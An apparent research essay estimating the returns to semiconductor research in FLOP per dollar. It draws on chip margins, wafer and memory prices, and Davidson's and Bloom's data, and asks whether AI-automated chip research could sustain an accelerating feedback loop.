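The largest part of a chip's price is the markup over its production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the production cost of the B200, a Blackwell model, with its reported selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. The gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 80%. Memory costs $2,900, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit, costs $1,100. Parts lost when packaging fails add about $1,000. The two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic cost $900, less than 3% of a $35,000 price.

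If Nvidia sold the B200 at cost, a dollar spent on chips would buy about 5.5 times as much computation. This gain could happen only once, and it would otherwise take six years at one doubling every 2.46 years.

Chip margins also affect how much energy efficiency raises FLOP/$. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the H100's gross margin above 85%, so a $30,000 chip cost less than $4,500 to make. If Nvidia had sold it for $4,500, the $3,000 of electricity would have been 40% of the total, and doubling FLOP/J would have raised FLOP/$ by 25%, rather than the 5% at a price of $30,000.

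Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. This is lower than the margin on the B200 alone, probably because Nvidia sells most of its chips inside servers and racks whose other parts have lower margins. The company expects 71% to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. Price equals production cost divided by one minus the margin, so customers pay 4.0 times the cost at a margin of 74.8% and 3.5 times at 71.5%, the midpoint of the forecast. If the margin fell to that midpoint and costs stayed the same, prices would fall by 12% and FLOP per dollar of hardware would rise by 13%. But the margin would also fall if parts became more expensive and Nvidia kept its prices the same, and then customers would get no more FLOP per dollar.

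Only a small part of Nvidia's margin pays for research and so could be counted in the price of progress. In the October quarter, its operating expenses, which include sales and administration as well as research, were $9.2 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. Operating profit was $77.5 billion.

Growth in FLOP per dollar understates technical progress when margins rise and overstates it when they fall. Suppose a chip designer's gross margin rose from 60% to 75% over ten years. Its prices would go from 2.5 to 4 times its costs, lowering g by 4.7 percentage points. If measured g were 28%, underlying growth would be almost 33%, and the estimate of r would be about a seventh too low.

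### Shortages and the price of a transistor

Chip factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers and charge by the wafer. For the B200, Epoch AI assumes a price of $17,000 per wafer on TSMC's 4NP process and estimates that about 60% of the large pieces of silicon cut from each wafer work. The H100 uses a closely related process. Ho and colleagues report that it measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors. About 63 pieces of that size fit on a wafer, so at the B200's wafer price and working share, one working piece costs about $450, or $5.60 per billion transistors.

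Wafers from newer processes cost far more. Dong's August 2026 article on TSMC's price rises, *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, gives a starting price of $30,000 for a wafer made with N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which is 10% to 20% more than for one made with the 3-nanometre N3. That puts an N3 wafer at roughly $25,000 to $27,000, about 50% to 60% more than a 4NP wafer. An N3 wafer must therefore carry 50% to 60% more working transistors to keep the cost per transistor from rising.

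Part of the increase comes from scarcity. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reports that TSMC had expanded N3 to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand. TSMC raised some N3 prices by up to 15% for the second half of the year, which made each transistor up to 15% more expensive on the same process. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports plans to raise prices on advanced processes by a further 5% to 10% in 2027, plus 10% to 15% for customers who want more capacity than they originally ordered. Dong reports increases of up to 10% even for old processes such as 28-nanometre, whose prices had not changed for three years.

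These increases have little direct effect on the price of AI computing, because silicon is a small part of that price. Adding 15% to the $900 cost of a B200's silicon adds $135, or 0.4% of a $35,000 price. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by Bernstein analysts that the company manufacturing the processors receives 2.5% to 3% of the capital cost of a GB200 data centre. Smaller transistors have lowered the cost of computing mainly by letting each chip do more, which spreads profit and the cost of memory, packaging and racks over more FLOP.

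A memory shortage reduces FLOP per dollar more. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that memory had reached that share and projects that it will rise further in 2026 as supply stays tight. Microsoft plans $190 billion of capital spending for its 2026 fiscal year, and about $25 billion of that, or about 13%, covers higher component prices and buys no additional computing.

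### Practice and scale

Manufacturers also get better at making a chip by making it, which economists call learning by doing. When packaging fails, the manufacturer has to throw away the memory and silicon inside. Epoch AI reports that Blackwell's packaging had a low success rate early in production and has since improved. Epoch AI's model covers success rates from 65% to 95%. The silicon and memory cost about $5,850 per working B200 at 65% and $4,000 at 95%, so that improvement would save about $1,850 per chip without changing the design.

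Larger volumes also spread fixed costs, such as chip design, over more units. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, while its operating expenses rose by 57% and so fell from about 10% of revenue to 8%.

The estimate of about 5 for r is based on attributing all these gains to research. Over the past few decades the industry has both done more research and made more chips, so it is hard to separate their effects using historical data. If AI systems took over chip research while the number of chip factories stayed the same, they could still find better designs and processes, but they would not get the savings that come from ever larger production runs. r would then be lower than the historical estimate.

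Price changes distort g more over a short record than over a long one. A 15% rise in price with no technical change lowers g by 7 percentage points when measured over two years, but by only about 1 point over fifteen. Margins and shortages can therefore distort the growth figures for 2023 to 2025 much more than those for 2006 to 2021.

### Returns in FLOP/$, limits in FLOP/J

Physics sets a minimum energy per operation for a given kind of chip, but no comparable minimum for the chip's price. Researchers therefore usually use FLOP/J to estimate how much chips can still improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* used it to estimate that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

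In an online discussion of that paper, a reader objected to FLOP/J as the measure, and its authors agreed that chip technology can improve in ways that don't raise FLOP/J. They said they had chosen the unit to get a clean estimate of the room left for each factor. They still believed their total for chip technology and chip production combined was right.

That is a reasonable defence of the total, but it leaves a problem for r. If FLOP/J measures chip technology, a cheaper way of making the same chip has to count as progress in chip production. But the r of about 5 comes from FLOP/$, which counts cheaper manufacturing as chip technology. Lowering this r because FLOP/J is approaching its limit therefore applies a limit on energy efficiency to returns that also include cheaper manufacturing.

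For the H100, cheaper hardware could raise FLOP/$ by up to a factor of eleven even if FLOP/J never improved again. If FLOP/J instead rose a hundredfold and the hardware cost the same per FLOP, FLOP/$ would rise by only about 10%. The two measures become linked only when hardware is so cheap that electricity makes up most of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. With the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, that is enough for about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, and FLOP/$ cannot exceed that however cheap chips become. Ho and colleagues conclude more generally that a limit on FLOP/J also caps FLOP/$ for as long as energy prices stay flat. Energy prices have fallen far more slowly than hardware prices, so the $/J term in Davidson and colleagues' footnote has probably contributed very little to FLOP/$ gains so far.

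### When power is scarce

All these cost shares assume that a buyer can get as much electricity as it wants at the market price. CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), a note from a consulting firm, suggests that energy may be a relatively small factor in the economics of data centres, but also reports waits of several years for gas turbines. A company facing such a wait can't avoid it by paying 7% more.

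At a site with a fixed power supply, total computing speed equals power multiplied by FLOP/J, so doubling the efficiency of the whole site doubles its output, however small the electricity bill. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares systems this way for 400-megawatt data centres. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does nearly twice as many FLOP/s as a rack of Nvidia's GB200s, but it draws so much more power that 400 megawatts support less computing. Nvidia now sells its systems on this basis. At its Taipei event in June 2026, it promised more output from fixed power budgets, according to Reccessary's *NVIDIA GTC unveils Vera CPU, AI factory platform*.

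Buyers who are short of power will pay more for an efficient chip, so its maker can charge a higher price. The maker then keeps some of the value of the gain in FLOP/J as profit margin, and measured FLOP/$ rises by less than the technical improvement alone would produce.

A fixed supply of power also changes the feedback loop, because better chips then let more AI researchers run only to the extent that they raise FLOP/J. The exponent that has to exceed 1 becomes the growth of FLOP/J divided by the growth of cumulative research. On past trends, r would be about 4.8 instead of 5.2, since g would be 26% instead of 28%. But once FLOP/J stopped improving, cheaper manufacturing could no longer keep the loop going.

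## Measuring research input and calculating r

To calculate r from the growth of FLOP/$, researchers also need the growth rate of cumulative chip research. They must estimate it from company accounts, and their choices about which research to count affect r about as much as the choices they make in estimating g.

### Company budgets and patents

Davidson took his spending figures from Bloom and colleagues, who gathered the research budgets of 30 chip companies worldwide and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Besides Intel and Samsung, the list includes early leaders now largely forgotten, such as Fairchild. Leaving out these early leaders would have made early research look too small and its later growth too fast, since Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

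Many of these companies also do research that has little to do with chips, so Bloom and colleagues used American patents to estimate the relevant share. Their broad measure counts all research at chip companies such as Intel, but only the semiconductor share at conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Their narrow measure counts only that share at every company, including Intel. Davidson used the narrow measure, including equipment makers. He extended it past 2015 using recent growth in research spending and adjusted it for inflation. Real spending grew about 10% a year at first and about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020. He estimated that annual spending was roughly $80 billion in 2022.

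Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, instead of using inflation-adjusted dollars, to get an "effective number of researchers". The OECD describes this as the number of scientists the budget could employ if all of it were spent on hiring them. It is higher than the real headcount because laboratories also buy equipment and materials. The 18-fold rise in researchers since the early 1970s is measured this way, and it means that the productivity of chip research halved about every ten years.

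Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary from an American economic research group, objected to calling this "harder". It counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times, and called it unsurprising that the next doubling should need 25 times as many researchers as the first. It was objecting to the treatment of exponential growth as the normal case, which makes little difference to r. A 25-fold rise in research is 4.6 doublings, and dividing the 25 doublings of density by 4.6 gives an r of 5.4.

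### From yearly spending to a cumulative total

If yearly spending were the input, a cut in the budget would make chips worse, so Davidson adds up the spending from every year instead. If S is spending in a given year and R₀ is all research before the records begin, then

R = R₀ + S₁ + S₂ + … + S

and the growth rate of the total is simply

g(R) = S / R

The annual growth rate of cumulative research is this year's spending divided by all spending to date. If spending $80 billion a year makes the total grow at 5.4%, the total is about $1.5 trillion.

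Nobody knows R₀ exactly. A common way to estimate it is to assume that spending had always grown at its early rate n, which gives R₀ = S₁/n. The assumption matters most for long series that start early. If spending grows 7% a year from 1970 to 2018, this method makes cumulative research grow at 7% too. With half that R₀, cumulative research grows at 8.4% a year over the whole period but at only 7.2% between 2008 and 2018, because by then R₀ is a small part of the total.

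Growth in the cumulative total also fell more gradually than growth in yearly spending. It was still between 5% and 6% in the early 2020s, when growth in yearly spending had slowed to about 4%. This lag explains much of the apparent conflict between Davidson's cumulative input, which grew 7.9% a year from 1970 to 2018, and the narrow measure of yearly effort in Bloom and colleagues, which grew only 4.8% a year from 1971 to 2014. Since R = S/g(R), the total almost doubled relative to yearly spending as its growth rate fell from about 10% to between 5% and 6%. Most of the remaining difference would disappear if graduates' pay rose about 2 percentage points a year faster than prices.

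By the same arithmetic, a research boom raises growth in FLOP/$ only gradually. Suppose spending has long grown at 5% a year and then begins to grow at 17%, as Davidson expects in an AI boom. Cumulative research grows at 8% a year after five years, 12% after ten and 16% after twenty. With r at 5.2, growth in FLOP/$ rises from 26% a year to 44%, 61% and 82% at those three points.

A sudden jump in the level of spending raises g(R) faster. If the industry doubled its budget overnight and then returned to 5% growth, g(R) would go from 5% to 10% at once and fall back to about 7% over ten years. Davidson's model includes faster growth in spending but no such jump, and he worried that this made his forecast too cautious. However, the power law assumes that research improves chips immediately. Real projects take years to reach a product, so the delay would be longer than the arithmetic suggests.

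### The four estimates

To measure output, Davidson took FLOP/$ for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast and the growth rate for graphics chips from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. He then divided g(FLOP/$) by g(cumulative input) and got four values of r.

| Period | g(FLOP/$) | g(cumulative input) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
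| GPUs, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

In the GPU row, cumulative research grows at 5.4% a year for sixteen years, which multiplies it by e^0.86, or 2.4. That is 1.25 doublings. Over the same period, FLOP/$ grows at 28% a year, which multiplies it by about 88, or 6.5 doublings. Dividing 6.5 by 1.25 gives 5.2, the same as dividing 28% by 5.4%.

Davidson took 5.2 as his median estimate of r. He thought the true value could be higher if returns went back to their long-run level, or lower if they had become worse than in 2008–2018. The estimate has the advantage of covering the type of chip that AI runs on, and its output data come from 470 GPUs. The trend in FLOP per dollar across those GPUs has little statistical uncertainty. The 95% interval for its doubling time is 2.24 to 2.72 years, which corresponds to an r between 4.7 and 5.7 if the input figure is right.

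The first three rows use only three values of FLOP/$, and the estimate for 2008–2018 depends heavily on the 2008 value. If the true 2008 value were twice as high, growth from 2008 to 2018 would be 16% a year instead of 23%, and r would be 3.0. If it were half as high, r would be 5.5. The estimate for 1970–2008 would stay between 7.0 and 7.4, because the same error would be spread over 38 years. An error of that size is quite possible, since FLOP/$ in a single year depends on which chips and prices a researcher picks. The apparent drop in r from 7.1 to 4.3 is therefore less certain than it looks in the table.

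The GPU row's input figure is less reliable than its output figure. Davidson reused the 5.4% from 2008–2018 for a period that began two years earlier and ended four years later. The effects of the extra years partly cancel out, because cumulative research was growing faster before 2008 and slower after 2018. If the right figure were half a percentage point higher or lower, r would be 4.7 or 5.7. Because the last two rows share the same input figure, they differ only in their measure of output and are not independent evidence about returns.

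### Which research counts

A much larger uncertainty is which research contributes to FLOP/$ at all. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in several ways. Transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year throughout their period, so dividing 35% by the growth rate of each measure gives a value of r for each and shows how much the choice matters. These values are for density, not FLOP/$, and they use yearly effort instead of a cumulative total.

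| Research counted | Rise in yearly effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 times | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and newer specialists such as memory makers at half weight | 11 times | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18 times | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, with the same half weights | 26 times | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow | 352 times | 13.6% | 2.6 |

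The last row is an extreme case. Intel was a tiny company in 1971, and the calculation credits Intel and AMD with progress that other chip companies and equipment makers also worked on. *Estimating Idea Production* points out that narrow measures of a young field often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from so little. Even without the last row, r ranges from 4.6 to 7.3.

Davidson's choice of the narrow measure probably makes r too high. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were in the semiconductor class, but by 2010 only 8% were, so the narrow measure counts only a small part of Intel's later research. That may be reasonable for transistor density, since the class covers semiconductor devices and ways of making them. However, most work on a processor's logic falls under computing in the patent system, and better logic, such as tensor cores, raises FLOP/$ even when density stays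 the same. Over 1971–2014 the baseline measure grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the narrow one. If the same gap applied to the GPU period, cumulative input would have grown at 7.4% and r would be 3.8.

A wider definition of research input tends to raise r instead, because large fields tend to grow slowly. Chipmakers depend on new materials, lasers and chemicals, so Davidson considered counting all research in computing and electronics, which he put at about $400 billion a year, or all of materials science. If the wider field had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research effort since the 1930s, r for GPUs would be 6.5. Bloom and colleagues also faced the problem of deciding which research to count. According to a passage quoted in *Estimating Idea Production*, they gave up on studying the falling price of light because they could not build a series covering the research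 on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

A narrow measure of research input might count only research on AI chips. Nvidia's research spending grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, according to Davidson, and dividing 28% by 14% gives an r of 2. But this measure leaves out the companies that manufacture Nvidia's chips and those that build the machines needed to make them. Between 2016 and 2021, research grew 17% a year at ASML but only 4% to 5% at TSMC.

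Davidson thought the narrow definition was more relevant over a few years, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. He thought the wide one was more relevant over decades, when progress may need an entirely new kind of computer. The choice of definition affects a forecast of FLOP/$ less than it affects r, because someone who counts only AI chips gets a lower r but should also expect that research to grow faster. Mixing the definitions causes errors, for example if someone multiplies an r of 5.2 for the whole semiconductor industry by the growth of Nvidia's research budget.

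The choice of definition does not cancel out in the same way in a feedback loop run by AI researchers. A wider definition gives a higher r, which makes acceleration more likely, but it also gives the AI systems more past research to double. If both fields' totals grew at the same rate, counting $400 billion a year instead of $80 billion would make the first doubling about five times as much work. It would be more than five times as much if the wider field had grown more slowly.

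### Dollars or researchers

Davidson's r measures the return to inflation-adjusted dollars, while Bloom and colleagues measure the return to researchers. When skilled workers' pay rises faster than prices, a constant real budget pays for fewer people each year. The number of researchers then grows more slowly than real spending, so the return to researchers is higher. If pay rose 1 percentage point a year faster than prices, cumulative input in the GPU row would grow at about 4.4% and r would be 6.4. If it rose 2 points faster, input would grow at 3.4% and r would be 8.2.

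Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages because they were testing whether a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. In a growing economy, employing the same number of researchers with the same share of the economy's equipment costs more every year. Dividing spending by a price index would therefore make the researchers' productivity appear to fall even if they made the same progress each year. Using GDP per person instead of graduates' pay gave similar results.

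A forecaster who starts from a company's budget needs the return to dollars, while one who asks what a million AI researchers could do needs something closer to the return to people. Davidson's 5.2 is somewhat cautious for the second purpose. The wage series is imperfect because it follows all male graduates. Bloom and colleagues note that the average graduate may have become less talented as more people go to college, in which case the pay of a graduate of fixed ability would have risen faster than the series shows. *Estimating Idea Production* adds that large increases in research spending can bid up the price of research, so that twice the money buys less than twice the research. Both errors would mean that real research effort grew more slowly than the figures suggest, and that r is higher.

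### Why the data cannot separate r from λ

If researchers get in each other's way, a year of spending S adds only S^λ to useful research. When S grows at a steady rate n, S^λ grows at λn, and so does the running total of useful research. Growth in FLOP/$ is then

g(A) = r·λ·n

The data supply g(A) and n, which leaves one equation for two unknowns.

In the chip results from Bloom and colleagues, lowering λ to 0.75 shrinks the yearly decline in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. Dividing density growth of 35% by 5.1% instead of 6.8% raises r from 5.1 to 6.9, but multiplying 6.9 by the λ of 0.75 gives about 5.1 again.

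To separate r from λ, researchers would need periods in which research growth changed and output responded. *Estimating Idea Production* shows that ordinary data give little help, since research and productivity in the American economy had a correlation of 0.974 between 1948 and 2014. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces the useful sample for separating the two effects to 1 − ρ² of its original size, so 67 yearly values are only about as useful as three. Even noiseless data would have to include at least four values of the output to determine all the model's parameters, and Davidson's long series has only three.

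Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results for several reasons. Measuring research input by spending already gives less weight to less talented researchers, because companies pay them less. Crowding is likely to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Economists also do not agree on a value for λ, and some have considered values above 1 because researchers can help each other.

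A λ below 1 slows the response to a boom. In the earlier example, spending growth rises from 5% to 17%. If λ is 1, FLOP/$ growth rises from 26% a year to 61% after ten years. If λ is 0.75 and r is 6.9, it rises, also from 26%, to only 53%.

### The calculation with current figures

In Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, g was 40% a year from early 2023 to late 2025, compared with the 28% used in Davidson's estimate. With g at 40%, r would be 7.4 if cumulative research still grew at 5.4% a year, and 5.0 if it grew at 8%.

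Davidson's spending series stops before 2023, but we can use the formula g(R) = S/R to calculate what each figure would require. The table starts with cumulative research growing at 5.4% at the start of 2023 and tracks it for three years under different growth rates for yearly spending.

| Growth in yearly research spending, 2023–2025 | Average growth of cumulative research | r if g is 40% |
|---|---|---|
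| 5.4% | 5.4% | 7.4 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 6.9 |
| 17% | 6.4% | 6.3 |
| 32% | 8.0% | 5.0 |

For cumulative research to average 8% growth, yearly spending would have had to rise 2.6-fold in three years, from about $80 billion to more than $200 billion. That seems like a large increase for the whole industry, though some companies have grown even faster. Nvidia's operating expenses, which also cover sales and administration, rose 57% in the year to October 2026. The annualized increase is about $13 billion, a sixth of Davidson's figure for the whole industry's research in 2022. It is therefore plausible that the industry's spending grew 10% to 17%, which would put r between 6 and 7.

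This is weak evidence that returns have improved since Davidson made his estimate. The 90% interval for g runs from 31% to 51%, so r could be anywhere from 5.7 to 9.4 with 5.4% input growth and from 3.9 to 6.4 with 8%. The 40% growth figure covers only data-centre AI chips, while the spending covers the whole semiconductor industry. If companies moved researchers from phone and laptop chips to AI chips, FLOP/$ for AI would rise faster even if the industry's total research did not. Counting only AI research would remove this problem, but that research has probably grown much faster than 17% a year, so r would be lower. A three-year estimate is too uncertain to replace Davidson's 5.2, though it gives no sign that r has fallen close to 1.

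### What dividing two trends cannot show

If two quantities grow exponentially, the ratio of their growth rates is constant, whether or not one causes the other. Chip research and FLOP/$ have both grown for decades, but so have the number of chips sold and the research budgets of neighbouring fields.

*Estimating Idea Production* tested whether data of this kind show any effect of research on output. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, it compared the usual model with one in which research has no effect (λ = 0). The test did not reject the second model at the usual significance level (p = 0.13). When the test was repeated on 100 simulated versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, as if more research slowed progress. The test did not cover chips, but the survey argues that a similar criticism applies to the other technologies Bloom and colleagues studied. It also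 cites critics who found the results for Moore's law especially sensitive to the choice of input.

For chips, a λ of zero is hard to believe, because engineers can trace particular gains to particular projects and transistors do not shrink without engineering work. It is more plausible that chip research caused only part of the gains. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, may have helped chipmakers. Such help would make chip research look more productive than it was, so it does not undermine their finding that its productivity fell. But it would also inflate the estimate of r. If a quarter of the growth in FLOP/$ came from outside discoveries and larger production runs, r would fall from 5.2 to 3.9.

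Cheaper computing also increases research spending, because it creates new uses for chips, which raises sales, and companies fund research from sales. Davidson estimated that the industry spent about $70 billion a year on research, roughly an eighth of its revenue of about $550 billion. Part of the link between research and FLOP/$ may therefore reflect the effect of progress on research spending.

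Davidson's estimates also come from a narrow range of growth in cumulative research, between 5.4% and 8.5% a year in all four rows of his table. The 17% he expects in a boom is twice the top of that range, and AI systems that doubled all past chip research within a year would make it grow at a continuously compounded rate of 69%. At such speeds researchers would probably duplicate more of each other's work, and experiments that take months in a chip factory would delay the rest of the work. The λ that applied to decades of gradual growth could then be too high, and r·λ would be lower than the historical 5.2 even if r had not changed.

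## From all research spending to the part AI could do

The estimate of about 5 for r applies when every input to chip research doubles, including engineers, laboratories, test equipment and materials. AI systems that took over the research would double only the cognitive work, so Davidson and colleagues cut r from 5 to 3 before applying it to a feedback loop.

### Counting only the thinking

Let K be the equipment and materials that researchers use in a year and L their labour. A standard formula for the year's research input is

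I = K^α · L^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.4, doubling both K and L doubles I, but doubling L alone multiplies it by 2^0.6, or 1.52. When both inputs grow steadily, cumulative research grows as fast as yearly research, so

g(FLOP/$) = r · [α·g(K) + (1 − α)·g(L)]

If equipment stays fixed, FLOP/$ doubles r(1 − α) times for each doubling of labour. With r at 5 and a cognitive share (1 − α) of 60%, that is 5 × 0.6 = 3 doublings. If equipment grew half as fast as labour, there would be 4 doublings, and if it kept pace, there would be 5.

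The threshold for acceleration changes in the same way. If R is cumulative research, and the budget and equipment are fixed, yearly research is proportional to R^(r(1−α)) rather than R^r, so the loop speeds up only if r(1 − α) is above 1. With r at 5, the loop would slow down only if thinking made up less than a fifth of research input.

Company accounts can supply a value for α. A company that wants the most research for its money hires people until another dollar spent on them adds as much as another dollar spent on equipment. Under this formula, it then spends the fraction 1 − α of its budget on labour.

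Davidson's 2023 report used an α of 0.3, which gives 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. In the data behind it, labour's share was 65%, or as high as 90% depending on how one classifies certain costs, so r(1 − α) could be from 3.3 to 4.5. But those data covered research in general, as does the 70% figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which comes from the US National Science Foundation. In the 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues assume 60%.

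Figures for chips support the lower number. Companies did $49.3 billion of research on semiconductors and other electronic components in the United States in 2022, according to *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table from NCSES, the American government's science statistics agency. Pay and benefits made up 52% of that. The share rises to 61% with stock-based pay and to 64% with temporary staff as well, compared with 68% for all industries. Multiplying an r of 5 by the shares for chips gives 2.6 to 3.2. For makers of semiconductor machinery, which the table lists separately, the share including stock-based pay and temporary staff was 57%.

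Labour costs are an imperfect measure of spending on cognitive work. Some of the pay goes to people who handle wafers or repair machines, which AI without a body can't do. If a tenth of the pay went to them, the cognitive share would fall from 64% to 57%. But the table also puts 19% of spending under "other", and AI might be able to do some of what that money buys. The table covers only work done in the United States, so it leaves out most of the research at TSMC, Samsung and ASML. Developing a manufacturing process probably takes more equipment per engineer than designing a chip, so the worldwide cognitive share may be somewhat below 60%. Even if the share were 40%, r(1 − α) would be 2.

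### Better chips also train better AI

When FLOP/$ doubles, the same budget runs twice as many AI systems. It also pays for twice as much computation to train the next model, which makes that model more capable. Davidson estimates that each doubling of training computation leads to between one and two doublings of a model's output per FLOP. Davidson and colleagues use the lower figure, one. Each doubling of FLOP/$ then produces two doublings of the AI's total output instead of one, which raises r from 3 to 6.

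If m is the number of times output per FLOP doubles when training computation doubles, the condition for acceleration becomes

r(1 − α)(1 + m) > 1

The answer is 6 at the lower figure, m = 1, and 9 at the upper figure, m = 2. If extra training added nothing, m would be 0 and the answer would still be 3.

The 6 now measures returns in the research AI can do on a fixed budget, not in FLOP/$. If thinking doubles once, that research doubles six times (a 64-fold rise), while FLOP/$ doubles three times (an eightfold rise). A forecast of computing prices should therefore use 3 if only thinking grows, or 5 if all inputs grow together.

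An m of 1 requires each copy of the better model to do much more useful work. Under the usual rule for sizing models, a hundredfold increase in training computation goes with a tenfold increase in the computation needed to run the model. Doubling the training computation therefore means each copy needs 1.41 times as much computation to run, and a budget that buys twice the FLOP runs only 1.41 times as many copies. For total output to rise fourfold, each copy has to do 2.8 times as much useful work as before. That seems plausible for hard research problems, which a better model may solve when no number of weaker ones could. It is less plausible for routine work that the weaker model already did well.

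*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models capability differently. In its model of AI research, efficiency gains give more research input per unit of computing, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. Davidson and colleagues start from a world where AI already does all the thinking, so no human-only tasks would be left. Capability gains of this kind would then add nothing, and r would stay at 3. Their r of 6 depends on smarter AI also being better at tasks it could already do.

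This is hard to settle by measurement because researchers have no agreed way of measuring intelligence, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). For software, Davidson and colleagues get around the problem by counting a gain in capability as one doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the AI's efficiency would. That makes the units consistent, but someone still has to find out how large the gains are.

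### When equipment runs short

The formula K^α · L^(1−α) is generous to AI in one respect. However scarce equipment becomes, another doubling of thinking always adds the same percentage to research. A more general version is

I = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the earlier formula. At σ = 0, researchers need the two in fixed proportions, and extra thinking without extra equipment is useless.

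*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates that σ was 0.7 to 0.8 for American research between 1968 and 2019, measuring output by patent applications. Research equipment grew by 3.4% a year and research labour by 2.1%, yet the paper concludes that a shortage of equipment held research back. The data cover the whole economy, so σ could be different for chip research.

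The table shows what a σ of 0.75 would mean for chip research if r is 5, thinking starts with a 60% share, and the amount of equipment never changes.

| Thinking, relative to the start | Research input if σ = 1 | Research input if σ = 0.75 | r × thinking's share if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 16 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 10.3 | 0.65 |

At σ = 1, the last column would stay at 3.0 in every row. At σ = 0.75, it drops below 1 once thinking has grown about 200-fold, and the loop begins to slow. If better chips also double output per FLOP, the slowdown begins at about 2,500-fold. Research input can never exceed 16 times its starting level, however much thinking AI supplies.

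So the loop could speed up for quite a while before equipment held it back. But if AI systems replaced chip engineers and immediately supplied a hundred times as much thinking, the relevant figure on the first day would be 1.2 rather than 3 (or 2.4 rather than 6).

Equipment wouldn't stay fixed for long. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. But that result concerns research across the economy, and in their main simulation AI fully automates software research but only 5% of research elsewhere. It provides little evidence about whether chip research could speed up by itself.

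Estimates of σ also depend heavily on the choice of model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power in AI research. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but σ is close to zero in a second model that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI. Chip research has a similar problem, since each new generation of transistors needs more elaborate experimental equipment than the last.

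The answer probably differs between kinds of chip research. Engineers can simulate a processor's logic before making it, so more thinking and computing can accomplish much of the research. Learning how a new material behaves in a transistor usually requires making one. I therefore expect the figure of 3 to hold up better for chip design than for manufacturing, but this is my judgement, and the evidence above includes no estimate of σ for either.

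### What AI already does in chip design

Recent evidence is mostly about design. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip design software, all now offer AI agents that help with design. Downing (2026) reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the three companies mean different things by "autonomous", and that older tools still check the work of all the agents. Synopsys plans to make its seven specialized agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

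AI is claimed to shorten chip design considerably. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an industry commentary on a Chinese business site, puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months and reports that AI is cutting it to less than a year. Its main example is OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño chip, which went from design to tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in about nine months. The start-up Cognichip promises to cut design from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, though this is the company's claim about its own product.

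These reports show that AI can supply some of the labour, L. They are much weaker evidence about r, because a chip that takes half as long to design isn't necessarily a better chip. Faster design also shortens only part of the process of getting a new chip into use. If design takes 21 months and manufacturing, testing and installation take another 12, cutting design to nine months shortens the whole process from 33 months to 21. Even if design were instant, the process would still take 12 months.

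### Delays in making the chips

Better software can run on every existing chip as soon as it is ready, but a better chip design helps only once factories have made chips that use it. Suppose the world's AI chips equal three years of factory output, and a new design doubles the performance of each chip. After a year of production, total computing power is 25% higher than it would have been with the old design. After three years it is 50% higher.

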